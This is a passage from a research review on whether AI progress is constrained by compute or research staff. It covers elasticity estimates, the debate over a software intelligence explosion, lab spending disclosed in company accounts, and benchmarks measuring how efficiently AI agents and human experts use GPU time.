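A deeper problem is that prices and quantities changed together. Compute got cheaper over the decade while compute per employee rose, and the regression attributes the rise to the fall in price. But labs also bought more compute because they discovered that larger models worked better, and because investors gave them the money. Better research methods could have raised both researchers' pay and the amount of compute each could use. To deal with this, Whitfill and Wu reran the regression using only the part of the price changes that followed general wage levels for skilled workers where each lab was based, which a single lab can't influence much. The estimates hardly changed, at 2.77 and 0.13. But if local wages also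 rose over the decade, the regression still can't separate the effect of prices from everything else that changed with time.

The method also assumes that labs could buy any mix of staff and compute at the going price. If a lab couldn't get enough GPUs, or couldn't find and train enough researchers within a year, its mix would partly reflect what was available.

Finally, the estimate uses the price of an operation, but more efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments at a given level of capability with the same GPU-hours. Suppose compute halves in price relative to staff while algorithms become four times as efficient. At the estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58, a lab buys six times as much compute per person. It can then run 24 times as many useful experiments per person, each at an eighth of the price relative to staff, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5.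 Correcting for algorithmic efficiency always moves the estimate towards 1, so staff and compute remain substitutes, but much weaker ones.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive". That seems fair, because the data rule out very little between fixed proportions and easy substitution. The answer depends mainly on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, which can't be inferred from labs' budgets.

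### The dispute between Epoch AI and Davidson

Economists and forecasters took up this question to find out whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own improvement on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. If compute and research labour are strong complements, extra labour from people or AI systems soon stops helping.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that experimental compute and research staff are complements. Of the areas of software it considers, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter but, as the article acknowledges, doesn't show that they complement staff. Fast progress may also have attracted the money for more compute.

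The article's second argument is an analogy with other industries, where the elasticity between labour and capital tends to be below 1. In 2014, for example, Oberfield and Raval estimated it at 0.7 for American manufacturing. The third argument is that programmers have been automating parts of research for decades, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, without dramatically accelerating science. That is weak evidence about compute, because the human tasks that the tools didn't speed up could also have held research back. Epoch AI itself rates all this evidence as low in quality and doesn't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

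Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve, disputes the analogy with manufacturing in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He asks how fast progress could get if a lab had unlimited research labour but no more compute. His model uses a parameter ρ (rho), related to the elasticity by σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83, and labour and compute have equal weights, progress is capped at about 30 times its present speed. The manufacturing estimate gives a cap that he rounds to six. Davidson finds a cap below ten implausible and is doubtful about one below 30, so he puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

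Davidson bases his doubts on conversations with AI researchers about what a lab could do with abundant labour. It could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and optimise every piece of software. A washing-machine factory with too many workers doesn't have these options. Some savings of this kind do exist. In the optimiser test by Pakhomov and colleagues, stopping early was worth almost five times as many GPUs. But nobody has observed a lab with unlimited labour, and Davidson admits that a sceptic can still accept the low cap.

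The cap also depends on how short of compute a lab is at the start. The cap is thirty if one percent more compute helps a lab as much as one percent more staff. If compute accounts for two thirds of the combined benefit, the same elasticity of 0.83 gives a cap of about eight. If it accounts for one third, the cap is about 240. Estimates of the cap can therefore differ thirtyfold even when they use the same elasticity.

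Two of Davidson's other objections apply to labs staffed by people. First, estimates from other industries come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, which is too little to predict the effect of a tenfold change. Second, elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce doesn't have enough machines for the new workers, but over time its managers find other ways to use them. Similarly, a lab that doubles its staff faster than its cluster might gain little in the first few months and more once people have learned to work with smaller experiments.

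The third is that the formula counts people but not their ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median. Eight guesses aren't much evidence, but hiring better researchers probably does save compute in a way that hiring more of them doesn't, because better researchers are better at choosing which experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu's model also treats all staff as alike, so a lab can't use it to decide whether to spend its wage budget on more people or better ones.

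Davidson also considers the near-frontier version of the formula and rejects it. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. The argument is weaker for a single lab. A lab that spends half as much on experiments as on its largest run can afford 500 experiments a thousandth the size of that run, whether the run costs $1 million or $100 million. The number of experiments per lab may have held steady while the world total fell. Whitfill and Wu assume it did, but neither they nor Davidson have measured it.

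The low estimates also have trouble explaining why labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper. With raw compute as the input and an elasticity of 0.7, that share should have shrunk. Anyone who believes in strong complementarity therefore almost has to believe that experiments must grow along with the models.

### Estimates from spending shares

Later work avoids the need for the elasticity by estimating only how much slightly more compute or staff would help a lab as it is now. If a lab divides its budget well, the last dollar spent on GPUs buys as much progress as the last dollar spent on staff. In that case, 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending.

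In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that compute made up 59 to 75 percent of OpenAI's research spending, and they use two thirds as their central figure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing models, which is consistent with that figure. With a compute share of two thirds and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between compute and staff, doubling the GPUs raises research effort by 59 percent, and doubling the staff raises it by 26 percent.

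The same shares also give an estimate of how much each input contributed to past growth. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, and its staff grew 2.3-fold a year. Weighted by their shares, these rates imply that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Three quarters of that growth came from compute, because compute grew faster and has the larger weight.

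The accuracy of these figures depends on the labs' own judgement. A manager who overrates GPUs will buy too many, and the spending share will then exaggerate what they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues note that even if a lab divides its budget poorly, its shares still show what its managers believe about the value of each input. The shares also hold only near the lab's current mix of inputs, so they can't be used to predict what would happen to a lab with a tenth of the GPUs.

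Growth rates also give a rough measure of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. If progress is steady, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ ÷ (1 − φ), which combines the parallel-work penalty with the difficulty of new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues put both growth rates at about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. Labs have had to triple their research effort every year to keep tripling their efficiency, and if a lab's staff and compute stopped growing, its percentage gains would shrink. The ratio is very uncertain because estimates of efficiency growth run from threefold to tenfold a year, and tenfold growth would make it about 2.

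### Limits on working in parallel

In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the penalty for parallel work sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times the research effort makes progress ten times faster, and a million times the effort makes it a thousand times faster. Ho and Whitfill regard this as a flaw, since even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

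*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) replaces the constant penalty with a ceiling. At any moment, a lab can divide, coordinate and combine only so much research work, and effort beyond that limit adds nothing until the lab's ability to do so improves. Trammell gives two reasons for the limit. The steps of a training run have to happen in order, however many GPUs a lab has, and large numbers of researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's plans and learn from each other's results.

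Trammell had large numbers of AI systems doing research in mind, and he thinks shortages of people and equipment usually held back past research more than limits on parallel work did. For a lab staffed by people, his model mainly adds a third option besides investing in researchers and GPUs, which is to raise the limit on parallel work. Better experiment tracking, shared code and tools for coordinating AI agents all do this.

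AI agents also blur the distinction between staff and compute, because labs can now use GPUs to do some of the work of staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of complementary tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share that grows as it improves. Compute can then replace people within a task, but if a lab speeds up only some tasks, the rest soon limit its progress. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which the paper acknowledges could strongly complement research labour. GPUs can therefore substitute for staff when they run agents and complement staff when they run experiments, and a single elasticity for all compute combines these two effects. Cunningham and colleagues treat the two uses of compute as separate inputs, but found no public data on how much labs spend on running models for research.

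### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be an experiment inside a lab. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomise staff. They admit this is expensive and suggest using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for people.

Their easiest suggestion to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answer for both would indicate the size of the parallel-work penalty. If managers expected 1.7 times the progress from doubling both, λ would be about 0.77. Comparing the answers for staff and compute would show which input the lab is shorter of.

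The survey would be much less informative about the elasticity. If the elasticity is 1, the gain from doubling both inputs equals the product of the gains from doubling each one alone. With equal weights and no parallel-work penalty, doubling both gives a factor of 2, while the separate gains multiply to 1.9 at an elasticity of 0.7 and to 2.15 at 2.58. Managers' guesses would have to be accurate to within a few percent to distinguish these cases. Asking about ten times the compute would distinguish them far better, but few managers have seen a lab's compute grow tenfold while its staff stayed the same.

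## What company accounts show about research spending and headcount

Whitfill and Wu had to guess most of their figures for research compute. Several labs' accounts have since become public and give a better idea of how the labs divide their money between GPUs and staff. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, later filed to sell shares in the United States, and a journalist obtained OpenAI's audited accounts.

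### The share that goes to final training runs

Denain and Wu compared the cost of three companies' final training runs with the companies' total spending on R&D compute. To calculate the cost of each run, they estimated its GPU-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Labs spend money on a model months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released about a quarter later.

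| Company | Spending period | Models released | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The error bars are wide. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of plausible prices and utilisation rates (the share of peak speed achieved). They applied each combination to every model, so errors in price or utilisation don't average out across models.

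The largest unknown for MiniMax is the training cost of its video model Hailuo 02, which has a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $51 million, or 4 to 36 percent of the company's R&D compute spending. Without the Hailuo models, the share of that spending that went to final training runs drops to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This share is too low because the spending total still includes video research.

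At OpenAI, most of the money for final runs probably went to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the same rental prices, the run would cost about $390 million at the middle of these ranges and $1.2 billion at the top. Even $1.2 billion would be about a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The finding that final runs took a minority of the money therefore seems reliable, but the differences between the three companies could easily be due to errors.

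Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy methods that already work and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because the sample has only three companies and MiniMax's result depends heavily on Hailuo.

These are also shares of spending, not of computation. If OpenAI's research got half as much computation per GPU-hour as its final runs because of waiting and failed jobs, the final runs would have accounted for about 18 percent of the computation, compared with 9.6 percent of the spending.

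### Conflicting figures for OpenAI in 2024

Press reports on documents OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 seem to contradict Denain and Wu's analysis. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* lists $3 billion for training that year, $2 billion for inference, $700 million for salaries and $500 million for data. Other reports put research compute at $1 billion. On those figures, research took a quarter of the $4 billion spent on R&D compute, while Denain and Wu's analysis implies that about nine tenths went to something other than final runs.

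Most of the conflict comes from OpenAI's broad use of "training". The final training runs of its released models cost about $500 million, so the other $2.5 billion it counted as training probably paid for exploratory work. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two together.

The $1 billion for research is also an amortised figure, meaning OpenAI spread the cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion, which brings R&D compute to $5 billion. Doubling is right only if no research costs from 2023 were left to write off. On a two-year schedule, the 2024 figure would include half of 2023's research spending and half of 2024's. If that spending doubled between the two years, OpenAI would have spent $1.3 billion on research in 2024. A range of $4 billion to $5 billion for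 all R&D compute is therefore safer than a single number. Even at $4 billion, the share for final runs would rise only to 12 percent.

The choice of ratio from these reports matters much more. OpenAI's own labels put its spending at one dollar on research compute for every three on training. Counting everything except final training runs as research gives about nine dollars of research for every dollar spent on final runs. Whitfill and Wu used the one-to-three ratio, so labs may have been able to run almost 30 times as many near-frontier experiments as Whitfill and Wu assumed, though a constant error of that size wouldn't change their elasticity estimate.

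The salary figure leaves out shares given to employees, which are a large part of pay at OpenAI. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a rough estimate by The Information that OpenAI had 1,500 employees in 2024, who cost $1.5 billion including equity. Based on $1 billion of research compute and $700 million of salaries, OpenAI would have spent 1.4 times as much on compute as on staff in 2024. Based on all R&D compute and all pay, it would have spent between 2.7 and 3.3 times as much.

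OpenAI's audited accounts show R&D expenses of $7.81 billion for 2024, according to TechSpot. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* first reported the accounts. The estimates above add up to $6 billion or $7 billion, depending on the figure for compute. Both totals are about the right size, and the higher one fits slightly better, but the audited total can't confirm any of the individual estimates.

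### What the newer accounts add

OpenAI's R&D expenses rose to $19.18 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about $8 billion of this went to compute, half of OpenAI's total compute spending that year. The audited accounts suggest a higher figure, because $10.59 billion of the R&D spending went to Microsoft, then OpenAI's main cloud provider. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by capefearadvisors, lists another $6.05 billion paid to Microsoft under cost of revenue, the expense of serving customers. If both payments were for compute, R&D accounted for 64 percent of that compute spending rather than half. At that share, R&D would have had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, instead of 900,000.

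OpenAI's R&D expenses other than compute appear to have grown faster than its compute expenses. They were about $3 billion to $4 billion in 2024. In 2025 they were $11 billion if compute cost $8 billion, or up to $8.6 billion if everything OpenAI paid Microsoft for R&D was compute. Part of the 2025 amount may have gone to cloud providers other than Microsoft. Much of it was probably employee stock, since *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025) reports that stock payments to employees were among the company's largest expenses in the first half of that year.

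The best breakdown of Anthropic's compute spending between research and serving customers still comes from the press. Using reports from The Information based on December 2025 projections, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, for a total of $6.8 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, makes that total plausible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, which would leave about $4.5 billion for the second half. The first half of 2026 cost $8.945 billion, so by these figures spending roughly doubled every six months.

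Anthropic's compute spending has since grown faster still. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. It is hard to judge how much of this went to research. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure expense was not quite four times as high, so the company may well have moved chips from research to inference to serve its many new customers.

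SpaceX's accounts are harder to use because its AI segment combines xAI with X, the social network formerly called Twitter. The segment spent $1.176 billion on R&D in 2024, including staff and data, so xAI's R&D compute must have cost less than that. For 2025, SpaceX disclosed increases rather than totals. Spending on infrastructure and cloud computing for R&D rose by $1.44 billion, and depreciation on GPUs rose by $1.673 billion. SpaceX's R&D compute expense for 2025 was therefore at least $1.4 billion. It was at most about $4.3 billion, which assumes that all the extra depreciation and an amount equal to the segment's entire 2024 R&D spending went to R&D compute.

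SpaceX's compute looks cheap next to that of labs that rent because SpaceX owns its equipment and reports only a share of the cost each year, as depreciation. It spent $6 billion on its Colossus data centre in 2024, which comes to $1 billion a year over the six years that Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus had about 167,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Renting that many at $2 an hour would cost $2.9 billion a year. Rent also covers electricity, maintenance and the cloud company's profit, so the two amounts aren't strictly comparable, but one lab could report almost three times the compute expense of another for the same chips.

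The Chinese prospectuses give the clearest breakdown, with separate figures for compute and staff. From January to September 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute, $38 million on inference and $48 million on staff. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute, $9 million on inference and $72 million on staff. Z.ai's R&D compute figure covers only what it paid other companies for computing, not work on its own machines.

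Denain and Wu give $141 million for MiniMax in the 12 months to September 2025, but Epoch AI's table gives $142 million for the last nine of those months, so one figure must be wrong or the two must cover different costs. If the 12-month total is too low, final runs accounted for less than 22.6 percent of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. Z.ai's figures are consistent with each other, but only if its spending rose from $33 million in one half-year to $183 million in the next.

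The size of a lab's business strongly affects how much of its compute is left for R&D. In the periods above, R&D took 95 percent of compute spending at Z.ai, 79 percent at MiniMax and 60 percent at Anthropic. Comparing labs by total compute therefore exaggerates how far a lab with few customers is behind in research.

### Chips used by five labs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips the largest American labs use for research, training and inference combined. The figures below, from its detailed documentation, are in thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

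| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 (276–485) | 1,740 (1,250–2,190) | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,580 (1,010–2,550) | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,720) | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,640) | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203 (171–237) | 635 (587–787) | 3.1-fold |

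These estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chip count from the data centre power capacity that OpenAI disclosed and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling each year. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gives a similar result for 2025 (1.64 million) and a higher one for 2024 (506,000). The SpaceXAI figures are also fairly reliable, because the company has stated how many GPUs it installed.

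The 2025 figure for Anthropic is less certain because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors how much power it thought Anthropic had. The figures for DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how much of the parent company's fleet goes to the AI lab.

The size of the gap between labs depends heavily on whether it is measured in dollars or chips. Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's, but by the end of the year Anthropic had 68 percent as many H100-equivalents. Epoch AI suggests that much of Anthropic's growth may have come too late in the year to add much to the annual bill. Anthropic also uses many Amazon and Google chips, which probably cost less than Nvidia's for the same computing power.

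Google pays even less for compute because it designs its own chips and doesn't rent from an outside cloud company. Epoch AI estimates that an H100-equivalent costs DeepMind less than a dollar an hour, under half of what cloud customers pay for Nvidia chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.76 billion in 2025 for a category that consists mostly of shared AI research, almost 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D expenses. By Epoch's estimate, any part of that spent on compute would have bought at least twice as much as a cloud customer could get for the same money. But the category also includes staff, data, legal costs and philanthropy, so it doesn't give a reliable figure for DeepMind's R&D compute.

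### Compute per research employee

In the next table, D marks figures that companies disclosed or that follow directly from disclosed figures, and E marks estimates. Pay covers all staff because the sources do not separate researchers and engineers from other staff. Amounts are for the period shown and are not converted to a full year.

| Lab and period | R&D compute | Pay, all staff | Research headcount | R&D compute per research employee | R&D compute ÷ pay |
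|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4–5 billion (E) | $1.5 billion (E) | under 1,500 (E) | over $2.7 million (E) | 2.7–3.3 (E) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8–10.6 billion (E) | | | | |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (E) | under $2.9 billion (E) | | | over 1.4 (E) |
| Anthropic, Jan–June 2026 | under $8.9 billion (D) | | | | |
| xAI, 2024 | under $1.2 billion (D) | | | | |
| xAI, 2025 | $1.4–4.3 billion (E) | | | | |
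| MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | $142 million (D) | $48 million (D) | | | 3.0 (D) |
| Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 | $183 million (D) | $72 million (D) | | | 2.5 (D) |

The headcount column is the least reliable. Even for OpenAI, the figure is a press estimate for the whole company, used as an upper limit on its research staff. Since the end of 2023, press reports of OpenAI's headcount have been about half the estimates from market research firms. If those firms are right, the lower limit on compute spending per research employee falls to about $1.3 million.

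At $2 per GPU-hour, $4 billion to $5 billion would rent 150 to 190 H100s for a full year for each of 1,500 employees. About half a billion dollars of that went to final training runs, which leaves 130 to 170 GPUs per employee for research. The number per person would be higher if only researchers and engineers were counted.

For the other labs, a missing headcount can be partly worked around, because the last column is linked to compute per employee:

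compute per employee = (compute ÷ pay) × average pay

OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai all spent roughly three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, but compute per employee also depends on how much each company pays its staff. At an annual rate, MiniMax spent $189 million on R&D compute and $64 million on staff. To match even the low figure for OpenAI, $2.7 million of R&D compute per employee, MiniMax could have had no more than about 70 employees, and their pay would have averaged about $900,000. Z.ai could have had no more than about 140, with average pay of more than $1 million. Both companies almost certainly employ more people at lower pay, so they have much less compute per employee than OpenAI.

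Anthropic's ratio could be well above 1.4, because the $2.9 billion covers all of the company's expenses except compute, including offices and marketing as well as pay. If pay made up half of it, the ratio would be 2.8, in line with the other three.

### Budgets as evidence of what managers believe

Compute made up 72 to 77 percent of what OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent on R&D compute and staff. That is slightly above the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill took as their central estimate for OpenAI. The share for research alone would be higher, because the pay figures include people who don't do research. The companies chose to buy GPU time when they could have spent the money on hiring more people, which is good evidence that their managers thought a lack of compute was limiting their progress. The Chinese companies divide their money in almost the same way as OpenAI, even though their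 staff are probably much cheaper relative to GPUs. An elasticity of substitution near 1 would produce that pattern, although three companies are too few to test it.

These figures don't show that spending three dollars on compute for every dollar of pay is the fastest way to do research. To show that, we would need to know what the same lab would have learned with fewer GPUs and more people. Financial accounts also don't measure research speed. A lab that wastes half its GPU-hours on badly planned experiments has the same compute bill as one that uses the same number of hours well.

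Managers also have reasons to pay for GPUs that have little to do with research. Unlike research scientists, chips rented for experiments can be used to serve customers if demand suddenly rises. A lab that expects its products to grow may therefore rent more chips than its researchers currently need. Cloud contracts often run for several years, and five years is typical according to industry analysts cited by Epoch AI, so a lab's compute bill in any year partly reflects forecasts its managers made long before.

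The prices may be unusual too. OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, $17.2 billion in 2025. A supplier that is also an investor can offer terms that an ordinary customer wouldn't get, or accept shares as part of the payment. A lab with such a partner might use a lot of compute because it is easy to obtain, even if another hundred engineers would speed up the research more.

Some of what companies spend to recruit researchers does not appear as pay. Meta spent $15 billion on a deal with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, largely to hire Scale's chief executive to lead Meta's AI work. Comparing Meta's salaries with its compute bill would leave out this spending.

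Stock grants make even the recorded pay hard to interpret. Suppose a lab promises each researcher a fixed number of new shares every year, and the share price triples. The recorded cost of those shares also triples, so the ratio of compute spending to pay falls even though the lab has the same researchers and GPUs. This may explain some of the growth in OpenAI's other R&D expenses in 2025. Without a count of research staff for both years, readers can't separate the effect of hiring from that of a higher cost per researcher.

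## Experiments on how much compute new ideas need

Company accounts can't show whether labs need all the compute they buy. A lab with fewer GPUs might learn just as fast by choosing its experiments better, or by using small experiments to predict how a method will perform in a large model. Several recent studies test the limits of each approach.

### Better choices in place of more GPUs

Research taste is the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results correctly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave human experts and AI models the same research problems and compared how much GPU time each needed to reach the same result.

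The eight tasks are open-ended and cover work such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that AI models can't learn the answers, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. In that task, the researcher starts with about 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to choose the best 500 million for training a small model.

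Each participant had one H100 for up to 40 hours of running time. Participants described their experiments in words, and the same AI coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code and reported the results, so programming skill had little influence. Participants could see each submission's score on one set of data, but their final result came from another set that they never saw.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested 20 AI models, usually with six runs per task, and calculated a compute multiplier for each run:

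compute multiplier = GPU-hours the best expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the model needed

The multiplier is the number of hours the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the number the model needed. The score used is the final score of whichever run ended lower, and that run counts as having needed all 40 hours. If a model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If it ends at a score that the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. The comparison is uninformative for models far above or below the experts, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, then converted the results.

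Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the GPU time of the best expert. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied widely between tasks. The comparison was strict because it set the model's average run against the best of several people. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, which shows that bad choices can waste almost an entire compute budget.

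Opus 5.5's lead was much smaller in final scores. After 40 hours, its improvement over a naive solution was only 1.14 times the best expert's. A multiplier of 2.3 means it typically matched the expert's final score after about 17 hours, so the remaining 23 hours added little. On problems where progress slows this much, a lab with twice the GPU-hours of another would probably also finish only slightly ahead.

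The experts also worked with very little compute by industry standards. They used 40 GPU-hours for a median of 67 hours of their own work, and GPU time made up only about 1 percent of the $9,123 average cost of an attempt. OpenAI had an estimated 130 to 170 research GPUs per employee in 2024. TasteVal therefore measures how much good choices are worth to someone with a single GPU, which might differ from their value to someone with a hundred.

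One part of the study suggests that extra thinking between experiments becomes more cost-effective as the experiments get bigger. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which raised its compute efficiency 1.38-fold and its total cost by 53 percent. Their other cost figures imply that the extra thinking cost roughly $140 per run. Matching the gain with 38 percent more time on one H100 would have cost only $38 at their price of $2.50 an hour. If every experiment had needed 100 GPUs, the same extra GPU time would have cost $3,800, while the thinking would still have cost about $140. The efficiency gain is uncertain, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain.

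### What TasteVal leaves out

Participants ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same GPU. It doesn't mean half as many GPUs would be enough, because time and GPUs aren't interchangeable when each experiment builds on the last.

The tasks also came with a fast and reliable score, which researchers at frontier labs often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had not attempted the harder version, but it suggests that measuring progress is a large part of the difficulty. In the best human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due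 to chance.

An AI reviewer classified 540 of the models' submissions and all of the experts', and found no component in any of them that was new to the literature. Most of the stronger submissions combined published methods. The results therefore provide little evidence about ideas as original as a new model architecture.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, so their experiment did not test the part of research taste that may matter most to a lab. Experienced researchers often disagree about which problems are worth pursuing. For a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, Anthropic estimated that researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six AI models write proposals based on the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published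 in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but did far worse on concrete approaches. This test can undervalue good ideas that nobody happened to try, but it gives no reason to think that AI models choose problems as well as they choose experiments.

Software can provide some of the benefit of good taste. In tests by Pakhomov and colleagues, unaided AI agents spent 52 percent of their GPU time on work needed to reach the answer and 22 percent on unnecessary work. The GPUs were idle for the rest. A perfect planner could therefore have finished up to 1.9 times as fast. Telling the agents to hurry or to keep every GPU busy didn't solve the problem, but a set of prompts and fixed rules removed more than 80 percent of the extra time.

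These savings are about twofold, far too little to offset a tenfold shortage of GPUs. They also help a small lab catch up only if its larger rivals choose less well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that this is unlikely, since the richest labs can pay for the best researchers, and that testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute in any case.

### Changing the compute budget directly

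Ho and Whitfill proposed giving human researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment. *RSIGym* (2026) provides an environment for a similar experiment on AI agents, in which an experimenter can change an agent's total budget and keep everything else fixed. The agent has to divide the budget among generating data, training models and evaluating them.

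Jaffe and Sherburn approximated smaller budgets by truncating completed runs. With any cut-off from 10 to 40 hours, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4, so its advantage over the experts depended little on the size of the budget. But everyone had planned for 40 hours, and a researcher who knows that only 10 are available might start with different experiments.

*RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten AI agents up to 1,000 GPU-hours each to train a language model and let them choose how much to use. Agents that used more GPU-hours did not produce better models. GPU-hours had a correlation of −0.21 with human ratings and −0.01 with progress on benchmarks, but with only ten agents, neither is distinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people rated its model above those of two agents that had used about 1,000. Agents may use more GPU-hours after a failed first attempt,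 which would hide any benefit of the extra compute.

*ResearchGym* (2026) reports a weak positive relationship between resources and results. Most gains came early, and performance levelled off after about nine hours. After that, agents used much of their compute for retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments, apparently because they lost track of what they had already done. Better agents can use longer compute budgets. In TasteVal, 43 percent of Fable 5.1's runs still improved after 30 GPU-hours, compared with 21 percent of the older GPT-5's runs.

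The number of experiments doesn't explain all the differences between agents either. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models compete to speed up the training of a small language model. It compared the models after equal amounts of time, equal numbers of experiments and equal amounts of generated text, and Fable and Opus 5 led in all three comparisons. The results were noisy, but they fit the evidence from TasteVal that which experiments an agent runs matters, as well as how many.

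### What past innovations cost to develop

Another approach is to start from ideas that worked and add up the compute used to develop them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did this for 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

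The table shows six of his estimates, converted here into H100-hours at 35 percent of peak speed.

| Innovation | Year | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the basic design of most language models | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 32 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 500 |
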